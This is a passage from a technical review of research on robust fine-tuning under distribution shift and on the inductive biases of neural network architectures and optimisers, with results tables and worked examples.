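| ImageNet | CLIP vision transformer | average of four tests | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

For fine-tuning and LP-FT, Kumar and colleagues tried six learning rates on each dataset and ran every setting three times. They chose the learning rate and the stopping point by accuracy on held-out ID data, and used the OOD data only for the final test. Developers usually have to choose this way too, because they don't yet have the OOD data their model will face. This search would have taken too much compute on ImageNet, so there they tried three learning rates with one run each, and split LP-FT's training time equally between its two stages.

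Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD tests. It led by 24 points on DomainNet and by 18 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but its lead averaged only 1.2 points on the other seven tests. LP-FT had the best OOD accuracy on every dataset except Entity-30, where it was within the margin of error of linear probing.

### Why DomainNet and CIFAR-10.1 came out differently

On CIFAR-10.1, fine-tuning beat linear probing by almost 10 points. Its creators collected the dataset by nearly the same procedure as CIFAR-10 and call the difference "a minute distributional shift". A method that does better on CIFAR-10 should therefore also do better on CIFAR-10.1, and fine-tuning reached 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 91.8% for linear probing.

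The shift from sketches to photographs is much larger. CLIP's pretraining data included many photographs, so its features probably suited them before any training on sketches. Linear probing, which keeps those features frozen, classified 87.2% of the DomainNet photographs correctly, compared with 55.3% for fine-tuning.

These two cases differ in their pretrained networks and training data as well as in the size of the shift. Fine-tuning was also less accurate than linear probing on new DomainNet sketches (84.5% versus 89.4%), so DomainNet is not a clean example of a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggest that its training set of about 20,000 images may be too small.

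STL is a better comparison for CIFAR-10.1, because the training data and pretrained network are the same and only the test images differ. Linear probing beat fine-tuning by 2.7 points on STL but trailed it by 9.6 on CIFAR-10.1. Similarly, linear probing was far ahead on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, but slightly behind on ImageNetV2, a close replication of ImageNet. These pairs are good evidence that the size of the shift itself matters.

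### Testing the explanation

Early stopping doesn't help in the linear model. To see whether it helps deep networks, Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test data to choose the settings for both methods, including the stopping point for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning rose to 61.3% and linear probing to 67.1%. The better method changed only on FMoW, where fine-tuning led by 40.2% to 37.1%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Late overfitting therefore explains little of the gap. The result fits the theorem, but also any other harm that occurs early in training.

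At a point in training where both methods had 97.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, LP-FT had 90.2% on STL and fine-tuning had 81.8%, so LP-FT is not just a better classifier overall.

Kumar and colleagues also repeated the Living-17 experiment with worse features, taken from a network trained with MoCo-v1, an earlier version of the method. Its ImageNet accuracy was 10% lower. Fine-tuning now did better both ID and OOD, with 96% and 71% accuracy against 92% and 66% for linear probing. Compared with the earlier experiment, OOD accuracy fell by 16 points for linear probing and about 7 for fine-tuning. The theory implies this result, but almost any theory would imply that freezing poor features is a handicap.

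As the most direct check, Kumar and colleagues measured how far training moved the features of each held-out image in Living-17. Fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. Across five datasets and both methods, ID features moved farther than OOD features in nine of ten comparisons.

The difference between 0.0188 and 0.0167 is statistically clear but only weakly supports the theory. In the linear model, the features of inputs at right angles to the training data don't move at all, whereas here the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID features. Some movement is to be expected, since a polar bear has much in common with a black bear, but the theory doesn't predict how much. Distance also leaves out direction, which matters because one head could suit both ID and OOD features if they moved the same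 way, however far, while equal movements in different directions could do a lot of harm. FMoW was the only one of the ten comparisons in which fine-tuning moved the OOD features farther than the ID features (0.056 against 0.049), yet linear probing had the higher OOD accuracy there too.

Features move much less under LP-FT, which is a stronger result, but it shows only that large feature changes and poor OOD accuracy tend to occur together. Under most theories, the features would barely move in a network that starts with a good head, because it has only small errors to correct. Refitting the head on OOD images after fine-tuning would be more informative. If the theory is right that only the head is wrong for these images, a new head should recover much of the lost accuracy, which would not happen if fine-tuning had destroyed the features.

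LP-FT did not always beat linear probing on Living-17. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the MoCo-v2 network with a CLIP vision transformer, OOD accuracy was 87.6% for linear probing, 86.1% for LP-FT and 81.5% for fine-tuning. The three methods ranked in the same order with a CLIP ResNet-50.

### Reliance on simple features

Fine-tuning might also do badly because it learns a shortcut. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested this in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* with images they called dominoes. Each joined a CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit, and the picture determined the label. Every class had its own digit, so a training image of a bird usually came with a 2. The digit is the simpler feature, in the sense that a decision boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the classes by digit.

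The OOD test used pictures from STL and shuffled the digits, so that only the picture was informative. When the digit had matched the class in 95% of training images, accuracy was 79.1% for linear probing, 60.2% for fine-tuning and 84.2% for LP-FT. When it had always matched, the figures were 77.0%, 27.0% and 75.5%. The digit and the picture then predict the training labels equally well, so which one a network relies on depends only on its inductive bias, and the fine-tuned network relied mostly on the digit. A network trained from scratch did worse, at 10.6%, which is about chance.

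This failure differs from the one in the theorem because it doesn't depend on inputs outside the training span. Both features were present throughout the training data. The two failures could still be related. A network pretrained on ImageNet already has good features for birds and trucks. Linear probing is mainly limited to those features, while fine-tuning can strengthen whatever predicts the digit.

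Trivedi and colleagues then made the first stage of LP-FT harder, for example by perturbing the features in the direction that made the head most uncertain. Accuracy with shuffled digits was at least 2 points higher than with ordinary LP-FT. On three real datasets the gains were smaller, and the features stayed about as close to the pretrained ones as with ordinary LP-FT, so less distortion can't explain the improvement. The team measured closeness with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that equals 1 when two networks arrange a set of images in the same way relative to one another.

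In their CIFAR-10 experiments, fine-tuning changed the features more than LP-FT did, with a CKA score of 0.68 against 0.79, but it was still more accurate than linear probing on both OOD tests. Kumar and colleagues had found linear probing more accurate on STL with the same type of pretrained network, so the order there seems to depend on details of training. LP-FT had the best average rank for ID and OOD accuracy, but fine-tuning ranked higher for resistance to adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations chosen to fool a network.

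### Language models and low-rank updates

Tomihari and Sato's kernel analysis predicts that LP-FT changes features less, and their measurements agree, which supports part of the distortion theory. Their accuracy results are less favourable to the theory. They trained the language model RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews and tested it on three other collections of text.

They also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a product BA of two thin matrices to it. Training changes only A and B, which together have far fewer entries than W₀. For the linear model, under the kernel approximation, Tomihari and Sato proved that LoRA behaves approximately like ordinary fine-tuning with the feature-learning part multiplied by σ²r, where r is the rank of the added matrix and σ² is the variance of A's starting values.

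| Method | Feature movement on Amazon reviews | ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 19.4 | 88.7 | 56.4 |
| LP-FT | 2.3 | 88.9 | 57.1 |
| LoRA | 11.6 | 86.1 | 58.3 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 2.2 | 88.2 | 54.8 |

Linear probing leaves the features unchanged but has the worst OOD accuracy in this table, so preserving features isn't enough. LP-FT moved the features about an eighth as far as fine-tuning did and scored less than a point higher. Linear probing followed by LoRA moved them just as little and did worse than fine-tuning. Results on individual test sets varied by up to 3 points between runs, so the order of the closest methods isn't certain, but linear probing trails by much more than that. Its poor result may mean that RoBERTa's original features don't suit sentiment well enough for the theory to apply.

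LP-FT may also work well in language models partly because linear probing, its first stage, gives fine-tuning a starting point that leads away from solutions that generalise badly. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined copies of BERT, an earlier language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Copies trained with ordinary fine-tuning fell into clusters separated by regions of higher loss. LP-FT made the copies much more alike. Linear probing is a convex problem, so it has no separate valleys to get stuck in, and every copy starts the second stage from about the same place.

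### The choice of optimiser

Later in 2022, Kumar, Shen and colleagues found in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* that the optimiser can matter as much as the head. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. A weight with consistently large gradients therefore moves less under AdamW than under SGD.

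When a CLIP vision transformer was fine-tuned on five datasets, including Living-17 and DomainNet, its average out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was 67.9% with SGD and 76.0% with AdamW. Linear probing fell between the two at 71.5%. On DomainNet, SGD averaged 72.8% with a margin of error of 18 points, which suggests that some runs went badly wrong, while AdamW averaged 89.2% and linear probing 89.1%. With AdamW, starting fine-tuning from a linear-probed head (LP-FT) no longer helped on average, with an accuracy of 75.7%.

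The problem was mainly in the embedding layer, the first layer, which turns image patches into lists of numbers. Its gradients were much larger than those of other layers, so SGD changed it too much. Freezing this layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, raised SGD's OOD accuracy to 75.9%. Freezing it under AdamW brought no comparable gain, which is consistent with AdamW already limiting changes to the layer. Controlled experiments with ResNets traced the large gradients mainly to pretraining with AdamW, so the problem arises when developers pretrain with AdamW and fine-tune with SGD.

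This result is consistent with the general idea that fine-tuning can damage useful features, but here the damage comes from oversized steps in the first layer rather than from a badly aligned head. LP-FT can reduce both kinds of damage because smaller initial errors produce smaller gradients in every layer, and with SGD it reached 75.0%. The three largest gaps in the original ten tests all came from CLIP networks, so the optimiser could account for part of them. The optimiser is a less likely explanation for the MoCo results, because Kumar, Shen and colleagues found little difference between optimisers on the older ResNets they tested.

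### Averaging weights and reusing the pretraining loss

CLIP can classify images without any fine-tuning by comparing an image's features with those of a written description of each class. Researchers call this the zero-shot model. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* introduced WiSE-FT, a method that fine-tunes this model and then averages the weights from before and after:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

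Here θ₀ is the zero-shot model's weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs poorly. It works here because accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights, as *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports. According to *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), averaging with α near 0.5 usually outperforms the fine-tuned model on both ID and OOD data. The paper's own training method was an exception, possibly because it moved the weights too far from the pretrained ones for the line between them to stay in a region of low loss.

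WiSE-FT shows that developers can recover lost OOD accuracy after training, without changing how training starts. The results fit the view that fine-tuning overwrites something useful, but they are harder to explain by the specific mechanism in the theorem. The head in these experiments starts from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which is already fairly accurate, and fine-tuning still lowers OOD accuracy. A random head therefore can't be the cause, although the zero-shot head may still be some distance from the ideal one.

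FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") removes the separate head. It turns each class label into a caption and continues training with CLIP's own loss, which rewards matching images to captions. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) found that FLYP had lower OOD accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, which is evidence that the new head isn't the main problem. But the paper used the same training schedule for every method, which may not have suited FLYP.

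### The trade-off in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still starts from the problem Kumar and colleagues described. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of models such as CLIP improves ID accuracy but significantly lowers OOD and zero-shot accuracy. It proposes preserving the geometric structure of the pretrained features, so that they keep their relative positions even if they move.

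The 2026 comparison used a small CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet. TPGM and SPD both limit how far the weights move from their pretrained values, and GRACE is the study's new method.

| Method | ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.4 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 56.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2 | 58.1 |
| FLYP | 72.2 | 55.3 |
| TPGM | 74.1 | 57.6 |
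| SPD | 73.7 | 57.5 |
| GRACE | 74.2 | 57.0 |

The trade-off is mild in this setting. Fine-tuning gained 11.5 points on ImageNet and lost less than one on OOD data. TPGM avoided that loss, with ID accuracy less than a point below fine-tuning's. WiSE-FT had the best OOD accuracy, but its ID accuracy was almost 5 points below fine-tuning's, so here it did not beat fine-tuning on both measures. GRACE's main gain was on adversarial images, where its accuracy was 22.4%, compared with 9.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. No method improved on zero-shot CLIP's OOD accuracy by as much as one point, even though each had trained on over a million labelled photographs of the same kinds of object.

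## How much of the bias lies in the architecture: random networks that fit the data

When a network is trained from scratch, its preference for one interpolating solution over another has to come from the architecture, the random starting weights or the training procedure. Researchers can isolate the first two by sampling networks with random weights without training them.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, sampled random weights for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and a function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can compute almost all of them. If random weights were equally likely to produce each function, no function would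 be likely to appear twice in any sample a computer could draw. In a sample of ten billion weight settings, some functions appeared many times, and these were simple.

### The prior over functions

The prior probability P(f) that random weights compute the function f can be calculated exactly for a single unit with two binary inputs. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise, and w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Two binary inputs allow 16 functions, so a uniform prior would give each a probability of 6.25%.

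| Function | Outputs for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 27.7% |
| Copy the first input | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4.8% |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4.2% |
| First input without the second | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3.5% |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.5% |
| Exactly one input is 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

The spread is uneven because some functions allow a wider range of weights than others. A sufficiently negative b gives "always 0" for a wide range of w₁ and w₂. AND needs w₁ and w₂ to outweigh b together but not separately. A single unit cannot compute the last function, so the bias against it is hard, while the other differences are soft biases.

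Training data turn this prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) · P(f) / P(S).

Here S is the training set. If the labels contain no noise, P(S | f) is 1 for a function that fits every example and 0 for any other, and P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. The data therefore rule out some functions, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the training examples are (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), all labelled 0. Only "always 0" and AND fit, with posterior probabilities of 95% and 5%. A random unit that fits these examples almost always predicts 0 for (1,1), although nothing in the data favours that answer.

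In the seven-input network, the function ranked r by frequency had a probability close to 1/(88.7r). The most common function therefore came up in about 1% of draws, and the thousandth most common in about one draw in 90,000. If the same formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can directly show only about the first eight, so the rest is extrapolation. Switching between normal and uniform weight distributions, or changing their variance, made little difference.

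### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Calling the common functions simple requires a measure of simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how little a string repeats itself. They wrote each function's outputs as a string of 128 digits, with the inputs in a fixed order. The Lempel-Ziv procedure reads the string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, ending each phrase as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string. The complexity is a rescaled count of the phrases.

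With four inputs, the string has 16 digits. A function that copies the last input gives 0101010101010101, which has three phrases: 0, then 1, then the remaining digits, which only repeat the beginning. The parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, gives 0110100110010110, which has seven phrases: 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1100 · 1011 · 0. Parity is easy to describe in words, so Lempel-Ziv complexity does not capture some kinds of regularity. It is a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues attach no special importance to it and found similar correlations with other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function.

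All the functions that came up often had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. This fits a bound from earlier work on input-output maps in general,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of the function, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound limits how common a complex function can be, but it doesn't require every simple function to be common. It also doesn't prove that a given network is biased at all. It describes the form that a bias will take if there is one, so the evidence for the bias itself comes from the sampling.

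The prior can also predict how well a network will generalise. If a network is drawn from the posterior after m training examples, its expected error ε satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The more likely random networks are to fit a training set, the smaller the upper bound on the error that those that fit it will make on new data. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, divided into two classes of five digits each. A convolutional network had an error of 2.3%, and the bound was 13.4%. On CIFAR-10, the error was 32.0% and the bound was 48.5%. When they randomised some of the labels, the probability of fitting the training set, P(S), fell by many orders of magnitude, and the bound rose along with the error. These bounds are loose, but they are below the 50% error of guessing.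 Classical bounds based on the number of functions a network can express usually are not.

### Whether training samples from the posterior

The bound applies to random networks that fit the data, but the networks in those tests were trained. To apply it to them, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD picks almost uniformly among the weight settings that fit the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption directly.

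They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different starting weights and stopped each one when it first classified every training example correctly. They then counted how often the copies produced each set of labels for the whole test set. To estimate the posterior probability of each set of labels, they used a Gaussian process approximation, which works because a random network's outputs approach a joint normal distribution as its layers get wider. This meant they didn't have to draw random networks until one happened to fit the training data.

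The two probabilities agreed closely for several architectures, on images, film reviews and radar data, and for variants of SGD such as Adam. Posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the functions SGD found were among the most probable. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias and that SGD has only a secondary effect, which depends on settings such as batch size.

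But a difference that matters a good deal for accuracy can look small on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude. For one of their two loss functions, they also calculated the posterior only for functions that the optimiser had already found, so this comparison could not reveal functions that have high posterior probability but that training does not find. The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, which is a problem if width changes how training behaves.

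### Weakening the preference for simple functions

A network that prefers simple functions might generalise well for some other reason. Testing this requires changing the preference and seeing whether accuracy changes too. That is hard with ReLU units, because the scale of the weights barely affects the prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, instead used tanh units, which flatten out for large positive and negative inputs. Increasing σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights, from 1 to 8 makes such a network more chaotic and weakens its preference for functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

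They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the networks with σ_w = 1 did much better than those with σ_w = 8. The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and neither kind of network could learn a very complex target.

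Even with σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that the prior still favoured them overall. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each one's prior probability falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely overall. The prior with σ_w = 1 was close to this balance. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^(0.2K), so an increase of 50 in K makes that level about a thousand times more likely.

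Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. They multiplied this probability by the prior for each level of complexity, and the predictions were good for both values of σ_w.

However, σ_w affects both the prior and the point where training starts, and large starting weights can by themselves make SGD find worse solutions. The successful predictions make this less likely to explain the whole difference, but a cleaner test would change the prior without changing the course of training.

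In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee also criticised the experiment's small scale, calling the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic". The researchers replied that the network could compute all 2¹²⁸ functions and could easily overfit, so it posed the same puzzle as a larger one. They had also found that a higher σ_w increased the error of fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They claim only to explain why networks generalise at all. They expect that SGD adds other useful biases, probably by enabling feature learning, and that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from such biases.

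### Guess-and-check

The most direct way to remove the optimiser is guess-and-check, which means drawing all the weights at random until a network classifies every training example correctly. That network is a single draw from the posterior, without any approximation about width. In the two-input example above, about 29% of draws would fit the three training examples. Larger training sets quickly make the method impractical. If each network labelled the examples by coin toss, fitting 16 examples from two classes would take about 65,000 draws on average, and fitting 32 would take about four billion.

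Chiang, Ni and colleagues argued in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser. They fitted networks using guess-and-check and other methods that need no gradients, and with few training examples these were about as accurate as SGD. They explained this with the volume hypothesis, which holds that among all the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. If so, almost any method that finds a fit would find one that generalises well.

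Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the result to the starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, that fit 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. When they drew every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check stayed about the same, because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which output is larger.

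SGD did badly when it started from the larger weights because it stopped learning too soon. Each update is smaller the more the correct class's score exceeds the other's. With the usual two-class loss, a lead of 1 multiplies the gradient by 0.27, and a lead of 20 multiplies it by about two billionths. Large weights produce large leads as soon as the network labels the training images correctly, so it hardly changes after that. Its decision boundary can stay very close to some of those images, giving it a small margin. With smaller weights, SGD can keep moving the boundary away from them.

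Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted all 16 images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The networks that generalise best therefore take up only a small part of the space of fitting networks, and SGD is biased towards them.

Even by their figures, the architecture plays a large role. Guessing would be right about half the time, so random networks, at 82.8%, covered 33 of the 46 percentage points between guessing and well-initialised SGD. But SGD made nearly four-fifths fewer errors than the random networks. Whether its effect is secondary therefore depends on whether one measures the gain in accuracy or the reduction in errors.

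### Width and depth

Guess-and-check can also show why larger networks often generalise better. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of a change in size to the architecture if it appears in both random and trained networks, and to SGD if it appears only in trained ones.

Widening the layers helped networks trained with SGD generalise better, but made little difference to those found by guess-and-check. Width also didn't change the probability that a random network fitted the training data. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD's implicit bias, which produced larger margins in wider networks. When the narrowest networks were trained on 400 images instead of a handful, they generalised much better while still fitting all the data, so good weight settings existed that SGD did not find from a small training set.

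Adding layers made guess-and-check less accurate, while SGD became less accurate or stayed the same. Deep random networks were also less likely to fit the training data. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They found the same general patterns in fully connected networks and small residual networks, and with pictures of birds and ships from CIFAR-10. All these experiments used very small training sets and two classes. Deep networks do very well with more data, and Peleg and Hein suspect that random ones would too, but guess-and-check is too slow to test this.

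Peleg and Hein also disagreed with Chiang and colleagues, who had found that width helps random networks when they compared networks with similar losses. ReLU networks can reduce their loss just by scaling up their weights, so a fair comparison has to correct for scale. Chiang and colleagues did this by dividing each output by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. According to Peleg and Hein, this correction isn't comparable across widths, and the trend reversed when they instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input. They based their main conclusions on test accuracy, which needs no such correction.

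Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, sought a provable answer in matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices has to reproduce an unknown low-rank matrix from too few measurements to determine it. As the layers become wider, guess-and-check gets worse until it is no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent is known to generalise well on such problems, so the optimiser is necessary here. With two layers, for example, guess-and-check fails because each entry of the product is a sum over all the hidden units. When there are very many units, the entries behave like independent random numbers, so knowing some of them gives no information about the rest.

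Alexander and colleagues found that depth helped, and proved that for linear networks with suitably scaled random weights, guess-and-check becomes perfect as the number of layers grows. Peleg and Hein observed the opposite effect of depth. The task probably accounts for much of the difference. In the linear case, the network has to find a low-rank matrix, and a product of many random matrices tends towards low rank. Depth doesn't give the same advantage in learning to classify digits from 16 images. Both studies found that depth can greatly change the architecture's bias, but whether the change helps depends on the problem.

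### The volume argument

Randomly chosen networks that fit the training data can generalise even when they have far more weights than training examples. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, explain this by counting weight settings. If a small network produces the correct labels, a huge number of weight settings make a large network compute the same function.

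Suppose the small network (the teacher) has d₀ inputs and k hidden units, and the large one (the student) has the same inputs and m hidden units. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The student computes the same function as the teacher if k of its units have the teacher's weights and the other m − k have an outgoing weight of zero, whatever their incoming weights. This fixes k(d₀ + 1) weights for the copied units and m − k for the others, a total of kd₀ + m. A random student therefore matches the teacher with probability p of at least Q^(−(kd₀ + m)).

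With 100 inputs, 5 teacher units and 1,000 student units, the student has 101,000 weights, but only 1,500 of them must take particular values for it to compute the teacher's function. The other 99,500 can vary freely. A function that needs more units leaves fewer weights free, so fewer weight settings compute it. A function is simple in this sense if a narrow network can compute it.

The number of copies of the teacher determines how much data guess-and-check needs. It finds a copy within 1/p draws on average, so it effectively chooses from a list of about 1/p functions drawn before it sees any data. A function with an error above ε fits N random examples with a probability of at most e^(−εN). The list contains at most about 1/p such functions, so any of them is unlikely to fit once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε. In the example with Q = 16, about 42,000 training examples are enough for 95% confidence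 that the error is below 10%. A bound that counted all 101,000 weights would require about 2.8 million examples.

Each additional hidden unit still lowers the probability of an exact copy, since it adds one more weight that has to be zero. The argument is therefore compatible with the result of Alexander and colleagues, who kept the data fixed while the width grew without limit. It also relies on weights that can be exactly zero, because exact copies have zero probability if the weights vary continuously.

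Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the argument to continuous weights by counting near copies. Let the small ReLU network have width w and depth d, and the large one width W and depth D. In each of the large network's D layers, about w units do useful work, and each of them has W incoming weights. So about wWD weights have to lie in small intervals around the right values, while the others are mostly free. Small deviations can grow as they pass through the d layers of the small network, so the intervals have to be narrower for a deeper one, which adds a factor of d. The resulting error rate is of the order

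wdWD/n,

where n is the number of training examples. This leaves out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs.

For w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 150,000. A standard bound based on the VC dimension, a measure of how many points a class of networks can label in every possible way, would have a numerator of roughly W²D², or 100 million. The theorem has several conditions:

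- The training inputs are independent draws from one bounded distribution, and the test inputs come from the same distribution.
- The labels are free of noise, and the small network reproduces the true function to within τ/2 on every possible input.
- The large network is wider than the small one and at least as deep, and all its weights lie between −M and M.
- The learner picks uniformly among the weight settings that fit every training label to within τ. An error is a prediction that misses by more than τ.

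The bound holds for the smallest such network that exists, even if no one knows what it is. Madhow and Wang also allow m of the labels to be wrong, which changes the rate to W(wD + m)d/n. This bound is weaker for wide networks. If 1% of the labels are wrong and W is 1,000, the wrong-label term, Wmd/n, is already above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Both versions assume that the test data come from the same source as the training data, so neither limits the error after a distribution shift.

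### Learning a different activation function

If the architecture biases a network towards simple functions, changing the architecture should change that bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. They replaced the ReLU with a curve made of short straight segments, with about 50 adjustable heights. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights while the curve stayed fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. Teney and colleagues measured the trained network's complexity by how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

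The usual preference worked well for image classification. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets, the learned curves did little or no better than the ReLU. Starting the search from a ReLU produced a curve very like the GeLU, a smooth version already in wide use. Starting from a flat line produced wave-like curves that did about as well.

The result was different when the network had to output the class of the same images as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten classes. ReLU networks were then much less accurate, and the learned curves clearly helped. The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions. A network that predicts a number has to jump between values that may have nothing to do with how similar the images look, and the preference for gradual change makes this harder.

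Tables of data often contain similar jumps, for instance between one day of the week and the next. On 16 such datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and a separate curve for each input column sometimes put the network ahead. On some of the datasets, however, a fairly simple function was best, so ReLU networks did quite well.

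The preference for simple functions was also a handicap in modular arithmetic, where ReLU networks showed the same delay between memorising and generalising that Singh and colleagues studied in transformers. Replacing ReLU with a learned, wave-like activation function made the network learn addition modulo 27 about ten times faster and almost eliminated the delay. Some of the networks with this activation function later lost accuracy on new sums if training continued, but the ReLU networks did not. Teney and colleagues have no explanation for this.

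These experiments used small, fully connected networks, and complexity didn't account for every difference. In one image task, networks with equally complex functions had different accuracies depending on their activation functions. The method also chose each curve by how well a network did after gradient training, so a curve could help by changing the course of training as well as the prior. Teney and colleagues provided evidence for the architecture's role by randomly perturbing the weights of trained networks. Perturbing the best network for one of the tables produced much more complex functions than perturbing the ReLU network did, so complex functions were more abundant around the best network, whatever path training took.

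They also tested whether an activation function could stop a network from taking a shortcut. Like the dominoes of Trivedi and colleagues, each image contained a digit and a CIFAR-10 picture that both predicted the label. A ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the picture was informative. An activation function learned to favour the picture shifted the network towards it, although accuracy stayed below that of a ReLU network trained on images where only the picture was informative. Learning this function required held-out images in which the digit was useless, so the researchers had to know in advance which feature they wanted. The shift also depended on stopping early, because with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit.

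## How gradient descent, Adam and Muon favour different features

Peleg and Hein linked SGD's good generalisation in wide networks to the large margins it reaches. A margin is a distance, which can be measured in more than one way. Different optimisers enlarge the margin under different distance measures, so they can weight the same features differently.

### Two kinds of margin

A linear classifier labels an input x as +1 if the score w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. Data are separable if some w labels every training example correctly. Rescaling w changes the scores but not the labels, so the margin divides the smallest score by the size of w:

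margin = minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖,

where yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. The size can be the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute weight.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent approaches the largest Euclidean margin. Their result covers losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). On separable data, the weights then grow forever, following

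w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here t is the number of steps, ŵ points in the direction of the largest Euclidean margin, and the remainder ρ(t) grows far more slowly, if at all. With a small enough step size, this holds for any starting weights, which is not true with squared error.

An example's influence on the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially as its score for the correct label grows. The examples nearest the boundary therefore soon account for almost all of the gradient, and the weights grow until their starting values contribute very little. The margin approaches its maximum slowly. Between the thousandth and millionth steps, the loss falls about a thousandfold, but the gap to the largest margin only halves. The boundary can therefore keep changing long after the training error reaches zero.

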